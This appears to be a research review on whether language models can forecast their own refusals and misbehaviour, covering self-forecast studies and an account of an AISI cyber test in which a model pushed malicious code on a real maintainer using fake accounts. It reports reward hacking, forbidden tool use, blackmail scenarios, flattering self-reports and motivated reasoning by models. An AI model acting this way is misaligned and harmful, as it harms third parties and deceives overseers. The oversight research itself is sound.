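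Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, across four temperatures, on four small open models, and labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 7% and 12% of prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label. Merging partial compliance with either of the other labels reduced this to about 5%.

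Some of that instability comes from the labeling. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge, itself a language model, gave inconsistent labels to 9 of 154 prompts whose five responses at temperature 0 were identical. But most of Larsen's prompts ask plainly for something harmful, and a set of borderline requests would probably be less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable.

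Newer models behave similarly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending models harmless prompts four more times after they had refused them once. The share of prompts that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gondil was therefore probably right that most requests have a nearly fixed outcome, though Gondil's experiment couldn't have shown it. A yes-or-no prediction is enough for those requests, but only a probability can be right for the rest.

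### Predicting from harm alone

A model could do well on this test just by recognizing harmful requests. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for level 3, labeled "borderline", and 57% for level 4, labeled "likely harmful". These rates fit Sonnet 4's total if it refused nearly everything at level 5. A rule that predicted refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would then have been right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4.

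However, Sonnet 4's errors differed from those the rule would have made. Sonnet 4 was right on 79% of the level 4 requests, where the rule would have been right on only 57%. It lost this advantage at level 3, where it made about 27 errors and the rule would have made one. So Sonnet 4 had some information about which likely harmful requests it would refuse, but it also predicted that it would refuse many borderline requests that it went on to answer.

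Gondil didn't ask the generic-agent question or have the models predict each other, so the experiment can't show whether that information came from self-knowledge. General knowledge of AI systems would be a poor guide to some models' refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology research prompts to 19 models, five times each. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models, so no single forecast about "AI agents" could be close for both extremes.

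Weidener and colleagues also suspect that the refusals they got from Anthropic's models depend partly on how users reach the model. Nearly all the refusals cited safety policy, which is consistent with the use of a few standard templates. If a separate filter produces some refusals, a model could predict its own response perfectly and still be wrong about what the user sees.

A prediction may also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Weidener and colleagues retested 36 of their prompts under four other system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three models.

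### Turning a five-point scale into probabilities

To compute ECE, Gondil had to convert confidence ratings into probabilities. The published figures are consistent with dividing each rating by five, so that a 5 becomes 100% and a 4 becomes 80%.

The prompt didn't tell the models this. A model with 90% confidence has no matching rating, and if it gives a 5, the analysis counts that as 100%. A rating of 1 becomes 20%, which makes little sense for a yes-or-no prediction, because a model that assigned its answer a 20% chance of being right should have given the opposite answer.

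Changing how confidence ratings are converted to probabilities can reverse the models' calibration ranking. When its confidence was 5, GPT-5.2 was right 89.8% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time. Reading a 5 as 90% instead of 100% would lower GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.095 to about 0.01 and raise Sonnet 4.5's from 0.017 to about 0.07, assuming nearly all the lower ratings were 4s. Sonnet 4.5's excellent calibration therefore depends partly on how the experimenter read the scale, a problem that asking for a percentage would have avoided.

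Llama's predictions were right 76.3% of the time at top confidence and, judging from the other published figures, about 94% of the time at lower confidence. No sensible way of converting its confidence ratings into probabilities would make them calibrated.

### Using confidence to choose what to review

Gondil proposes accepting predictions made with the highest confidence and sending the rest to a person. This approach depends only on whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, so it doesn't matter how confidence is converted into probabilities. The last two columns below follow from Gondil's figures.

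| Model | Share with top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy of the rest | Share of all errors in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% | 20% |
| Llama 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% | 6% |

A person who reviewed the 15% of predictions in which Sonnet 4.5 was least confident would find about two-thirds of its errors. With GPT-5.2, they would find a fifth of the errors by reviewing the least confident 13%, only a little better than reviewing the same number at random. With Llama, they would find 6% of the errors by reviewing the least confident 21%, much worse than random.

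An overseer can still use Llama's predictions if it ignores the model's confidence. Almost all of Llama's errors were predicted refusals, so an overseer could trust the predictions that Llama would answer, and review only the predicted refusals. In general, how much to review depends on how harmful an error would be.

Both schemes assume that the errors will have the same pattern on other requests, but accuracy varied noticeably by topic. On hate speech, the Claude models' predictions were 99–100% accurate, while GPT-5.2's were only 82% accurate, its lowest score on any topic. On weapons, the four models' accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Each figure comes from only about 90 requests, so small differences between topics may be due to chance.

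### What counts as a refusal

Gondil asked models "Will you refuse to answer this request?" without defining refusal. In the main results, Gondil counted a response such as "I can't do that, but I can do this" as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models' predictions changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changed.

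The stricter definition also raises GPT-5.2's signed bias from −1 point to at least +31, even though the predictions and responses are the same. Its accuracy of 56.8% under the stricter definition means about 389 errors. At most 55 of these can be refusals that it failed to predict, because counting fewer responses as refusals can't add to that number. The remaining errors, at least 334, must be wrongly predicted refusals.

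OpenAI's training probably explains why the definition matters so much for this model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, to give as much help as its safety policy allows instead of choosing between answering and refusing. The reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, so a bare refusal earns little even when it is safe. When asked for the exact specifications of a circuit to ignite fireworks, GPT-5 declined to give the numbers but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. If GPT-5 had been asked beforehand whether it would refuse, it could reasonably have predicted either "yes" or "no".

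Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest group of biology prompts. A prediction about such a model needs more than two outcomes. An overseer could ask for the probability of each of Gondil's four labels, or whether the response will contain a specific piece of information.

### Rules and individual requests

An overseer could ask a model for its general policy instead of asking about one request at a time. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then checked whether their responses followed those rules. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to refuse every request in 36 of the categories. Across all 45, it refused 56% of the original harmful prompts and 19% of reworded versions.

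The share of responses that matched the stated rules ranged from 25% for Llama to 80% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. But o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13 categories, and Mittal left those out of its score. Reworded prompts outnumbered the originals by 20 to 1, so these scores mostly measure whether a model follows its stated rules when someone disguises the request.

The models and prompts differ from Gondil's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a rule of absolute refusal predicts refusal with 100% probability for every request in the category, including requests the model would recognize as exceptions if it saw them. Its errors are also the more dangerous kind for an overseer concerned about misuse, because each one is a harmful request that the model said it would refuse and then answered.

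## Predicting how often one would behave badly

Besides refusals, overseers would like to predict lying, cheating and misuse of tools, especially in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to forecast how often they would misbehave in these ways. The researchers also collected forecasts from other sources to test whether a model's own forecast contains any information specific to that model.

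### Nine behaviors and twelve models

The study uses nine evaluations, most of them adapted from public benchmarks.

| Evaluation | Behavior | One condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | An exam subject |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | An exam subject |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points | An exam subject |
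| MASK | Asserting something the model disbelieves, under pressure | A topic and a style of prompt |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently about a loan or job because of an applicant's demographics | A type of decision and a demographic group |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool as pressure rises | A task scenario |
| Airline policy (τ²-bench) | Making a booking change that company policy forbids | A customer request |
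| Airline transfer (τ²-bench) | Handing the customer over to a human | A customer request |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or leaving someone to die | A scenario with a particular goal and threat |

The researchers measured each model's rate in each condition. For sycophancy, the model answers 20 questions in an exam subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of its correct answers that the model abandons. The final test had between 7 and 33 conditions per model, depending on the evaluation.

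For the basic forecast, the model reads a description of a situation and estimates, as a whole-number percentage, how often it would take the action in such situations. Each description covers many prompts, so this is a looser target than distributional calibration. A model could exactly forecast how often it caves on law questions without knowing which ones would make it cave.

Six of the twelve entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a small amount of reasoning.

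Blandfort and Pawar's main score is the correlation between forecasts and measured rates across conditions. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a model gives higher forecasts for the conditions where it does the behavior more often. Like discrimination, it doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores zero. They report signed bias separately.

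Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation below 1 with the measured rates, because those rates come from limited samples. If sampling error varies as much between conditions as the true rates do, the expected correlation for a perfect forecaster is about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the *noise ceiling*, for every model on every evaluation and left out results where it was below 0.71. They also left out cases where a model's measured rate was the same in every condition, since there was no order to predict.

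### Taking the model out of the question

When asked how often it would give up a correct answer, a form of sycophancy, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every exam subject. In a worked example, it also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant in general. When it saw the exact questions and the user's objections, its forecasts varied and had a correlation of +0.20 with its behavior. But the average rate at which other models gave up correct answers in each subject correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at +0.37, and can be calculated without asking Llama anything.

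The full study has several such controls. In one, the generic-agent question, the model receives the same information but forecasts what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Another averages the other models' forecasts of their own behavior. The table gives correlations with the target model's behavior, averaged over all models and evaluations.

| Information given | Model's forecast about itself | Model's forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
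|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The model predicted better when it saw the exact items, but not when it was asked about itself. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within the margin of error, and the 95% confidence interval limits any advantage from asking about the model itself to at most 0.03.

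The +0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A group could therefore beat the model's own forecast even if the model knew somewhat more about itself than any one of the others did. Another test avoids this problem by comparing each model's forecasts with every model's behavior. On average, the forecasts correlated +0.27 with the forecaster's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. If the forecasts relied much on self-knowledge, that gap should be larger.

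Models also had no special advantage in predicting from their own records. Given its measured rates in some conditions, a model predicted its rates in the remaining conditions with a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. Sonnet 4 might simply be a better forecaster, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models make predictions from the others' records. They did as well with other models' records (+0.25) as with their own (+0.24).

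The best predictor was the other models' measured behavior, at +0.53. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone has to run those models in the same conditions first, and Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a reference point rather than a standard that self-predictions must meet. For an overseer, this means test results from similar models may be more useful than a new model's predictions about itself.

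### How much there was to know

If all models behaved alike, a forecast about AI agents in general would be just as good as self-knowledge, and the comparison would reveal little. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each model's behavior is its own. If the other models' average rates have a correlation of r with a model's rates, and the noise ceiling is c, the model-specific share is

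1 − (r/c)².

For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is 56%. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for different models. It was about 10% for reward hacking and about 97% for the airline-policy tasks.

The airline-policy tasks are therefore where self-knowledge could have helped most. The other models' behavior did not predict a model's own behavior there (the correlation was −0.09), but the models' forecasts about themselves reached only +0.11, even with the test items. This is also one of the weakest measurements in the study. Each correlation is based on seven conditions, and the forecaster saw only the start of what could be a long conversation with a persistent customer. A model could know its own tendencies well and still fail to predict how such a conversation would go.

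The models may have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the other models' behavior, forecasts based on the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with the remaining variation, mostly because of sycophancy and DiscrimEval. This correlation is an upper limit on self-knowledge, because a careful reader without self-knowledge might notice things in the items that the average of the other models misses.

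More capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for basic self-forecasts was only 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful improvement.

### The favorable shift

The models also underestimated how often they would behave badly. Their basic self-forecasts had a signed bias of −0.19 across all nine evaluations and −0.42 on PropensityBench. PropensityBench gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that works equally well, and increases the pressure to use the forbidden one. Every model forecast that it would never use the forbidden tool. A constant forecast of 0% has a bias equal to minus the actual rate, so the models included in the −0.42 figure used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time.

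Blandfort and Pawar tested how much of this error comes from asking a model about itself. They compared the model's forecasts of its own behavior with its answers to the generic-agent question, measuring both against how the model actually behaved. Some shifts in the table differ slightly from the result of subtracting the listed values because of rounding.

| Evaluation | Bias, asked about itself | Bias, asked about AI agents in general | Shift from naming the model |
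|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| MASK | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| Airline policy | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| PropensityBench | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Capability | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

Naming the model in the question lowered its forecasts by an average of 0.15 across the six evaluations of harmful behavior, but raised them for exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model. Models therefore give more flattering forecasts when the question is about themselves.

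A model that predicts less bad behavior from itself than from AI agents in general can still be right about itself. On reward hacking, the models' self-forecasts were almost exactly right on average, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, the models understated how often they would behave badly, and nearly all of the understatement remained when the question was about AI agents in general. There, the models seem to underestimate bad behavior by AI agents in general and to predict only slightly less of it from themselves.

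People also predict their own behavior too favorably. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews research finding that people overestimate how generous they will be and how often they will follow through, while observers who rely on base rates judge them more accurately. But outsiders don't always correct the error. In 6,150 online prediction markets that people opened about their own futures, "yes" outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied.

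### A forecast or a policy

A model asked "Would you?" may state a policy instead of estimating a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by changing only the subject of the prompt's final question. 72% of answers were exactly 0 when the question was about the model, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general. In some of the answers that changed most, the model said it would not do such a thing itself but estimated a frequency for a typical assistant, reasoning that such assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user.

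"I would not give up a correct answer" may be a sincere statement of policy even if 0% is the wrong forecast of how often the model would give one up. An overseer who wants the forecast can easily get the policy instead by asking a question that begins with "Would you".

Better instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried asking models to report how they would actually act, not what the user might want to hear. They also tried describing exactly how they measured the behavior, but models then denied some kinds of misconduct more strongly. On reward hacking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% when the description referred to the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points. When the researchers wrote the question in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave informative forecasts about PropensityBench, with a correlation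 of about +0.47, but the other models they tried did not.

### What a corrected forecast would be worth

An overseer who added 42 points to every self-forecast on PropensityBench to correct for the bias would probably make some forecasts less accurate. The bias figure of −0.42 excludes three of the twelve entries (GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning) because they never used the forbidden tool in the final test, which left no variation to score. Like the others, these three forecast 0%, and they were right as far as the test could measure.

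Models that often used the forbidden tool therefore gave the same forecast as models that never did. Adding 42 points to every forecast would make them right on average for the first group and 42 points too high for the second. An overseer choosing between these models would still see the same number for all of them. Correcting each model's forecast separately would help, but that requires measuring each model's behavior, and all the useful information would come from those measurements.

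Even after correcting a particular model's forecasts, an overseer also can't learn much from them about where it will misbehave. Suppose the overseer adjusts both the average and the spread of the forecasts as well as possible. If their correlation with the actual rates is r, their typical error (root mean squared error) will be √(1 − r²) times the error from always forecasting the model's average rate. The error falls by about 0.1% with a correlation of 0.04, by 3% with 0.24, and by 15% with 0.53, the figure for predictions of other models' behavior.

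When an overseer can't measure the behavior directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest showing models the exact items and asking how AI agents in general would behave. Those forecasts had a signed bias of only −0.02, because large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. They overstated lying on MASK by 28 points and understated forbidden tool use on PropensityBench by 19. Their average absolute error was 24 points, compared with 23 when the same models forecast their own behavior. Asking about agents in general therefore made the forecasts much less biased on average, but no closer to the actual rates.

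Its answers also differ from the self-forecasts by more than the self-forecasts' flattering bias. When the exact items were shown, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of only +0.43 across conditions. They were about equally accurate but often disagreed about which conditions were worse.

### Limits of the experiment

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main predictions before looking at the final test results. Nine of the thirteen held, one held partly and three failed. One of the failed predictions was that self-knowledge would be concentrated in PropensityBench and exam accuracy, where the development data had shown signs of it. They added the analysis of the favorable shift after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

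The paper lists several limits on its findings. The nine evaluations are public, and the models' training data may describe them, which should make forecasting easier and so strengthens the negative result. The models reasoned only briefly or not at all. Long agent tasks are expensive, which kept the samples small, and the best-behaved models often had too little variation to score. The estimates of the model-specific share depend on which other models are compared. A single percentage may also lose information, since a model might be able to predict that it caves to users who sound like experts but be unable to express this in one number.

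The experiments also can't show whether models behave better because they recognize a test. GPT-5.5's perfect record on PropensityBench could be how it usually behaves, or it could have recognized that the forbidden tools were bait. If it behaves worse outside tests, its forecast of 0% is too low for the situations an overseer cares about most.

The researchers also can't fully tell whether the models don't know how often they would behave badly or are strategically misreporting it. To make admissions easier, they asked some models only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in, so that no answer admitted to any particular one. This didn't improve the forecasts, which is some evidence against the idea that the models know their rates and are hiding them. The models' forecasts of their exam accuracy were also weak, even though they have little to hide there, and this too counts somewhat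 against the idea. The researchers also trained some models on records of their own behavior, but the gains were narrow.

### Questionnaires and what they measure

Other researchers have asked models to describe themselves in questionnaires. The models often answer by rating their agreement with statements such as "I tend to add disclaimers". A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency, so such ratings can't be mean-unbiased or calibrated. A researcher can only check whether higher ratings go with more of the behavior.

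*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models to see whether each one's behavior changed along with its questionnaire answers as the temperature, system prompt and other settings varied. The four behaviors were taking risks in a card game, giving in to social pressure, adjusting confidence honestly, and making stereotyped associations. One kind of questionnaire measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other kind asked about the specific behavior, for example whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game.

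When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at +0.40 on average, excluding the stereotype task. The correlation between people's stated intentions and their behavior is similar. The Big Five answers were almost unrelated to behavior.

In separate conversations, much of the agreement disappeared.

| Behavior | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
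|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to pressure | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The results for giving in to pressure suggest why. The models answered the questionnaire fairly similarly in the two arrangements, but how much a model gave in under given settings after the questionnaire was unrelated to how much it gave in without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behavior. A model that has just considered a policy tends to follow it. The +0.47 therefore reflects the effect of asking, and an overseer who asks in one conversation and deploys the model in another shouldn't expect the same agreement.

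Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, gave answers that clearly matched their behavior across separate conversations. Giving models a detailed character to play made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but did not make their behavior match those answers.

In the stereotype task, unusually, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Their answers were still informative, because an overseer could reverse them, as with the reversed forecaster in the first section. But the overseer would first have to measure enough behavior to discover that the answers were backward.

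Perhaps personality questionnaires fail because they were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary responses for the same five qualities.

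Models that rated themselves higher on a quality were hardly more likely to get higher ratings from people, with an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

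Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements. The models' ranking in one format was almost unrelated to their ranking in the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's answers can therefore be consistent from run to run without reflecting a stable fact about its behavior. Contreras recommends using the questionnaire to study how models describe themselves, not to predict what they will do.

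*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also gives discouraging evidence about individual models, finding that for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behavior. But self-ratings may pick up large changes in a model more easily. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models whose training had made them misaligned rated themselves as more harmful, in line with their measured harmfulness, and that their ratings shifted again after further training realigned them. Telling a badly misaligned model from a realigned one is much easier than ranking 25 ordinary assistants by caution.

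### Typical behavior and actual rates

The questionnaire in *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to asking for a forecast, because every answer describes something the researchers could observe. They ran models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified the models' behavior in 23 respects, including when they ask the user questions and how they respond to criticism. They then gave 14 of the models the questionnaire, asking each question ten times. They told the models to choose the option that best described what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do.

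A model's most frequent prediction matched its most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices. But the same predictions matched other models' most common behavior 48.7% of the time, so here too most of the accuracy seems to come from knowledge of AI assistants in general. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 5, whose predictions matched its own behavior in 57% of the 23 respects and other models' behavior in 32%, a difference of about six respects. With 14 models, one or two large gaps could be luck, and Claude Haiku 4.5's predictions matched other models' behavior better than its own.

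Song, Yang and colleagues also compared how often models chose each option with how often they behaved that way. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the average similarity was 0.479, lower than the 0.581 that choosing options at random would have scored.

This second comparison is unfair to the models, because the question asked what they typically do, not how often they do it. Suppose a model admits its mistakes in 60% of revisions and in the other 40% explains the change without accepting fault. If it chooses "admits its mistakes" all ten times, it has answered the question correctly, but its similarity score is only 0.6. Splitting its answers evenly would score 0.9. The rounding forecaster in the first section is in the same position.

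Some of the gaps are too large for this to explain. Models chose the option of explicitly admitting a mistake in 96.4% of answers, but they explicitly admitted one in only 22.9% of the revisions where the researchers could judge this. Explicit admission was the most common behavior for only one of the 14 models, so for the other 13 the answer was wrong even as a description of their typical behavior.

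Some errors, though, made the models look worse than they were. In 67.9% of answers, models said they apply the user's requirements inconsistently from one output to the next, but they did so 27.4% of the time. They also overstated how often they present a result without visibly checking it (75.7% predicted, 59.6% actual). The researchers caution that their data don't establish a general bias toward desirable answers.

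## Rare and serious acts: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test

Blandfort and Pawar could score self-predictions only where models misbehaved often enough to measure. But the acts that worry overseers most may occur once in thousands of tasks, or only in situations nobody thought to test.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did at the time. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

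In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026).

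Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The behavior was therefore not rare under these conditions. A mistake in the instructions made some runs nearly impossible to complete within the rules, but the behavior also occurred in runs without that mistake. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behavior was in other settings.

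### The replays

Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the attack would affect real people.

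Mythos 5 then continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only made preparations. This implies a true rate of at least 89%, at 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

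Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

These rates measure how often a model continues an attack already under way, which may be very different from how often it starts one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

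### A judgment is not a forecast

Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about harm, scope and whether the maintainer was real, but not how likely it was to continue. Their questions therefore elicited judgments and factual beliefs. An answer such as "This would be harmful" is a judgment about an act, not a forecast of whether the model would do it.

Mythos 5 could therefore have correctly judged that the attack would harm a real person and correctly predicted that it would almost certainly continue anyway, so the replays don't show that it predicts itself badly. But an overseer can't use the judgment to forecast whether Mythos 5 will stop. Someone who read "this is harmful and out of scope" and expected it to stop would have put the chance of an attack near 0%, when it was at least 89%.

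Researchers could test the forecast itself with only one more question. They could give the model the same summary, ask in how many of 100 runs it would continue the attack, and compare its answer with how often it did so in the runs they already have. The generic-agent question would again serve as a control.

There are at least two reasons a model's judgment might not guide its behavior. One is that harm often doesn't come up in the model's reasoning while it works. In the replays where a model attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A direct question makes the model consider harm it might otherwise have ignored.

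The other is that the model may talk itself out of the judgment. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. They see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion a model needs to finish its task influences how it weighs the evidence.

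A policy such as "I would never attack a real person" is a bad forecast if the model is likely to wrongly conclude that the person isn't real.

The model's beliefs can also change during a task. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and as the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence it had seen didn't justify this change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the command results and judged that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. A forecast made before a long task may therefore rest on beliefs that the model no longer holds when it acts.

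### How averages hide rare acts

Suppose a model forecasts a 0% chance of doing something catastrophic in each of 10,000 cases, then does it in ten of them. The average forecast is 0% and the actual rate is 0.1%, so the signed bias is only −0.1 percentage points. By that measure, the forecasts are far better than almost any in the previous sections.

Two other forecasters illustrate what the average doesn't measure. The selective forecaster gives 5% to 200 cases, including all ten catastrophes, and the alarmist gives 10% to 500 cases, also including all ten. Both give 0% to the rest.

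| Forecaster | Signed bias (percentage points) | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination | Catastrophes given a forecast above 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00100 | 0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| Selective | 0 | 0 | 0.00095 | 0.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Alarmist | +0.4 | 0.004 | 0.00130 | 0.98 | 10 of 10 |

The forecaster that always predicts zero beats the alarmist on bias, ECE and Brier score, but it gives no warning of any catastrophe. All three forecasters have the same per-instance accuracy, 99.9%, because none of their forecasts is above 50%. The selective forecaster would let someone find every catastrophe by checking 2% of the cases, but its Brier score is only 0.00005 better than that of the forecaster that always predicts zero.

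These scores average over all 10,000 cases, and the behavior doesn't occur in 9,990 of them. Discrimination does separate the useful forecasters from the useless one, however rare the behavior is. But it can't be computed until the behavior has occurred at least once, and with ten occurrences the estimate would be rough.

Logarithmic scoring penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a single catastrophe after a forecast of 0% makes the total penalty infinite. That is arguably too harsh here, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for whole-number percentages. A model that expects to misbehave once in 1,000 runs has to answer 0%, the same as a model that expects never to misbehave.

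### What a clean record can show

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has failed to solve a hacking exercise by the permitted means. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5 in 1%. Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in one of 300 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300, and GPT-5.5 in none of 500.

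If an act has probability r in each of n independent runs, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

A model that attacks in 1% of runs would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 runs without an attack. At 95% confidence, Opus 5.5's clean record therefore rules out rates above about 1% on these scenarios, but not lower ones. If its rate were just under 1%, it would attack nearly 100 times in 10,000 similar runs.

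Approximately, n clean runs rule out rates above 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. A single attack raises the limit only slightly. Mythos 5.1's one attack in 300 runs is compatible with rates up to about 1.6%, so the two records barely distinguish the models.

Even the 1% limit is optimistic, because the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario almost fully determines what a model does, repeated attempts add little information about new scenarios, and the limit is closer to 3%. The runs in the July test weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

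A model may also score zero because it had little opportunity to attack. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Both scored zero on the final step, but GPT-5.5 may be more likely to attack where doing so is easier. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants, and the same cautions apply to that result.

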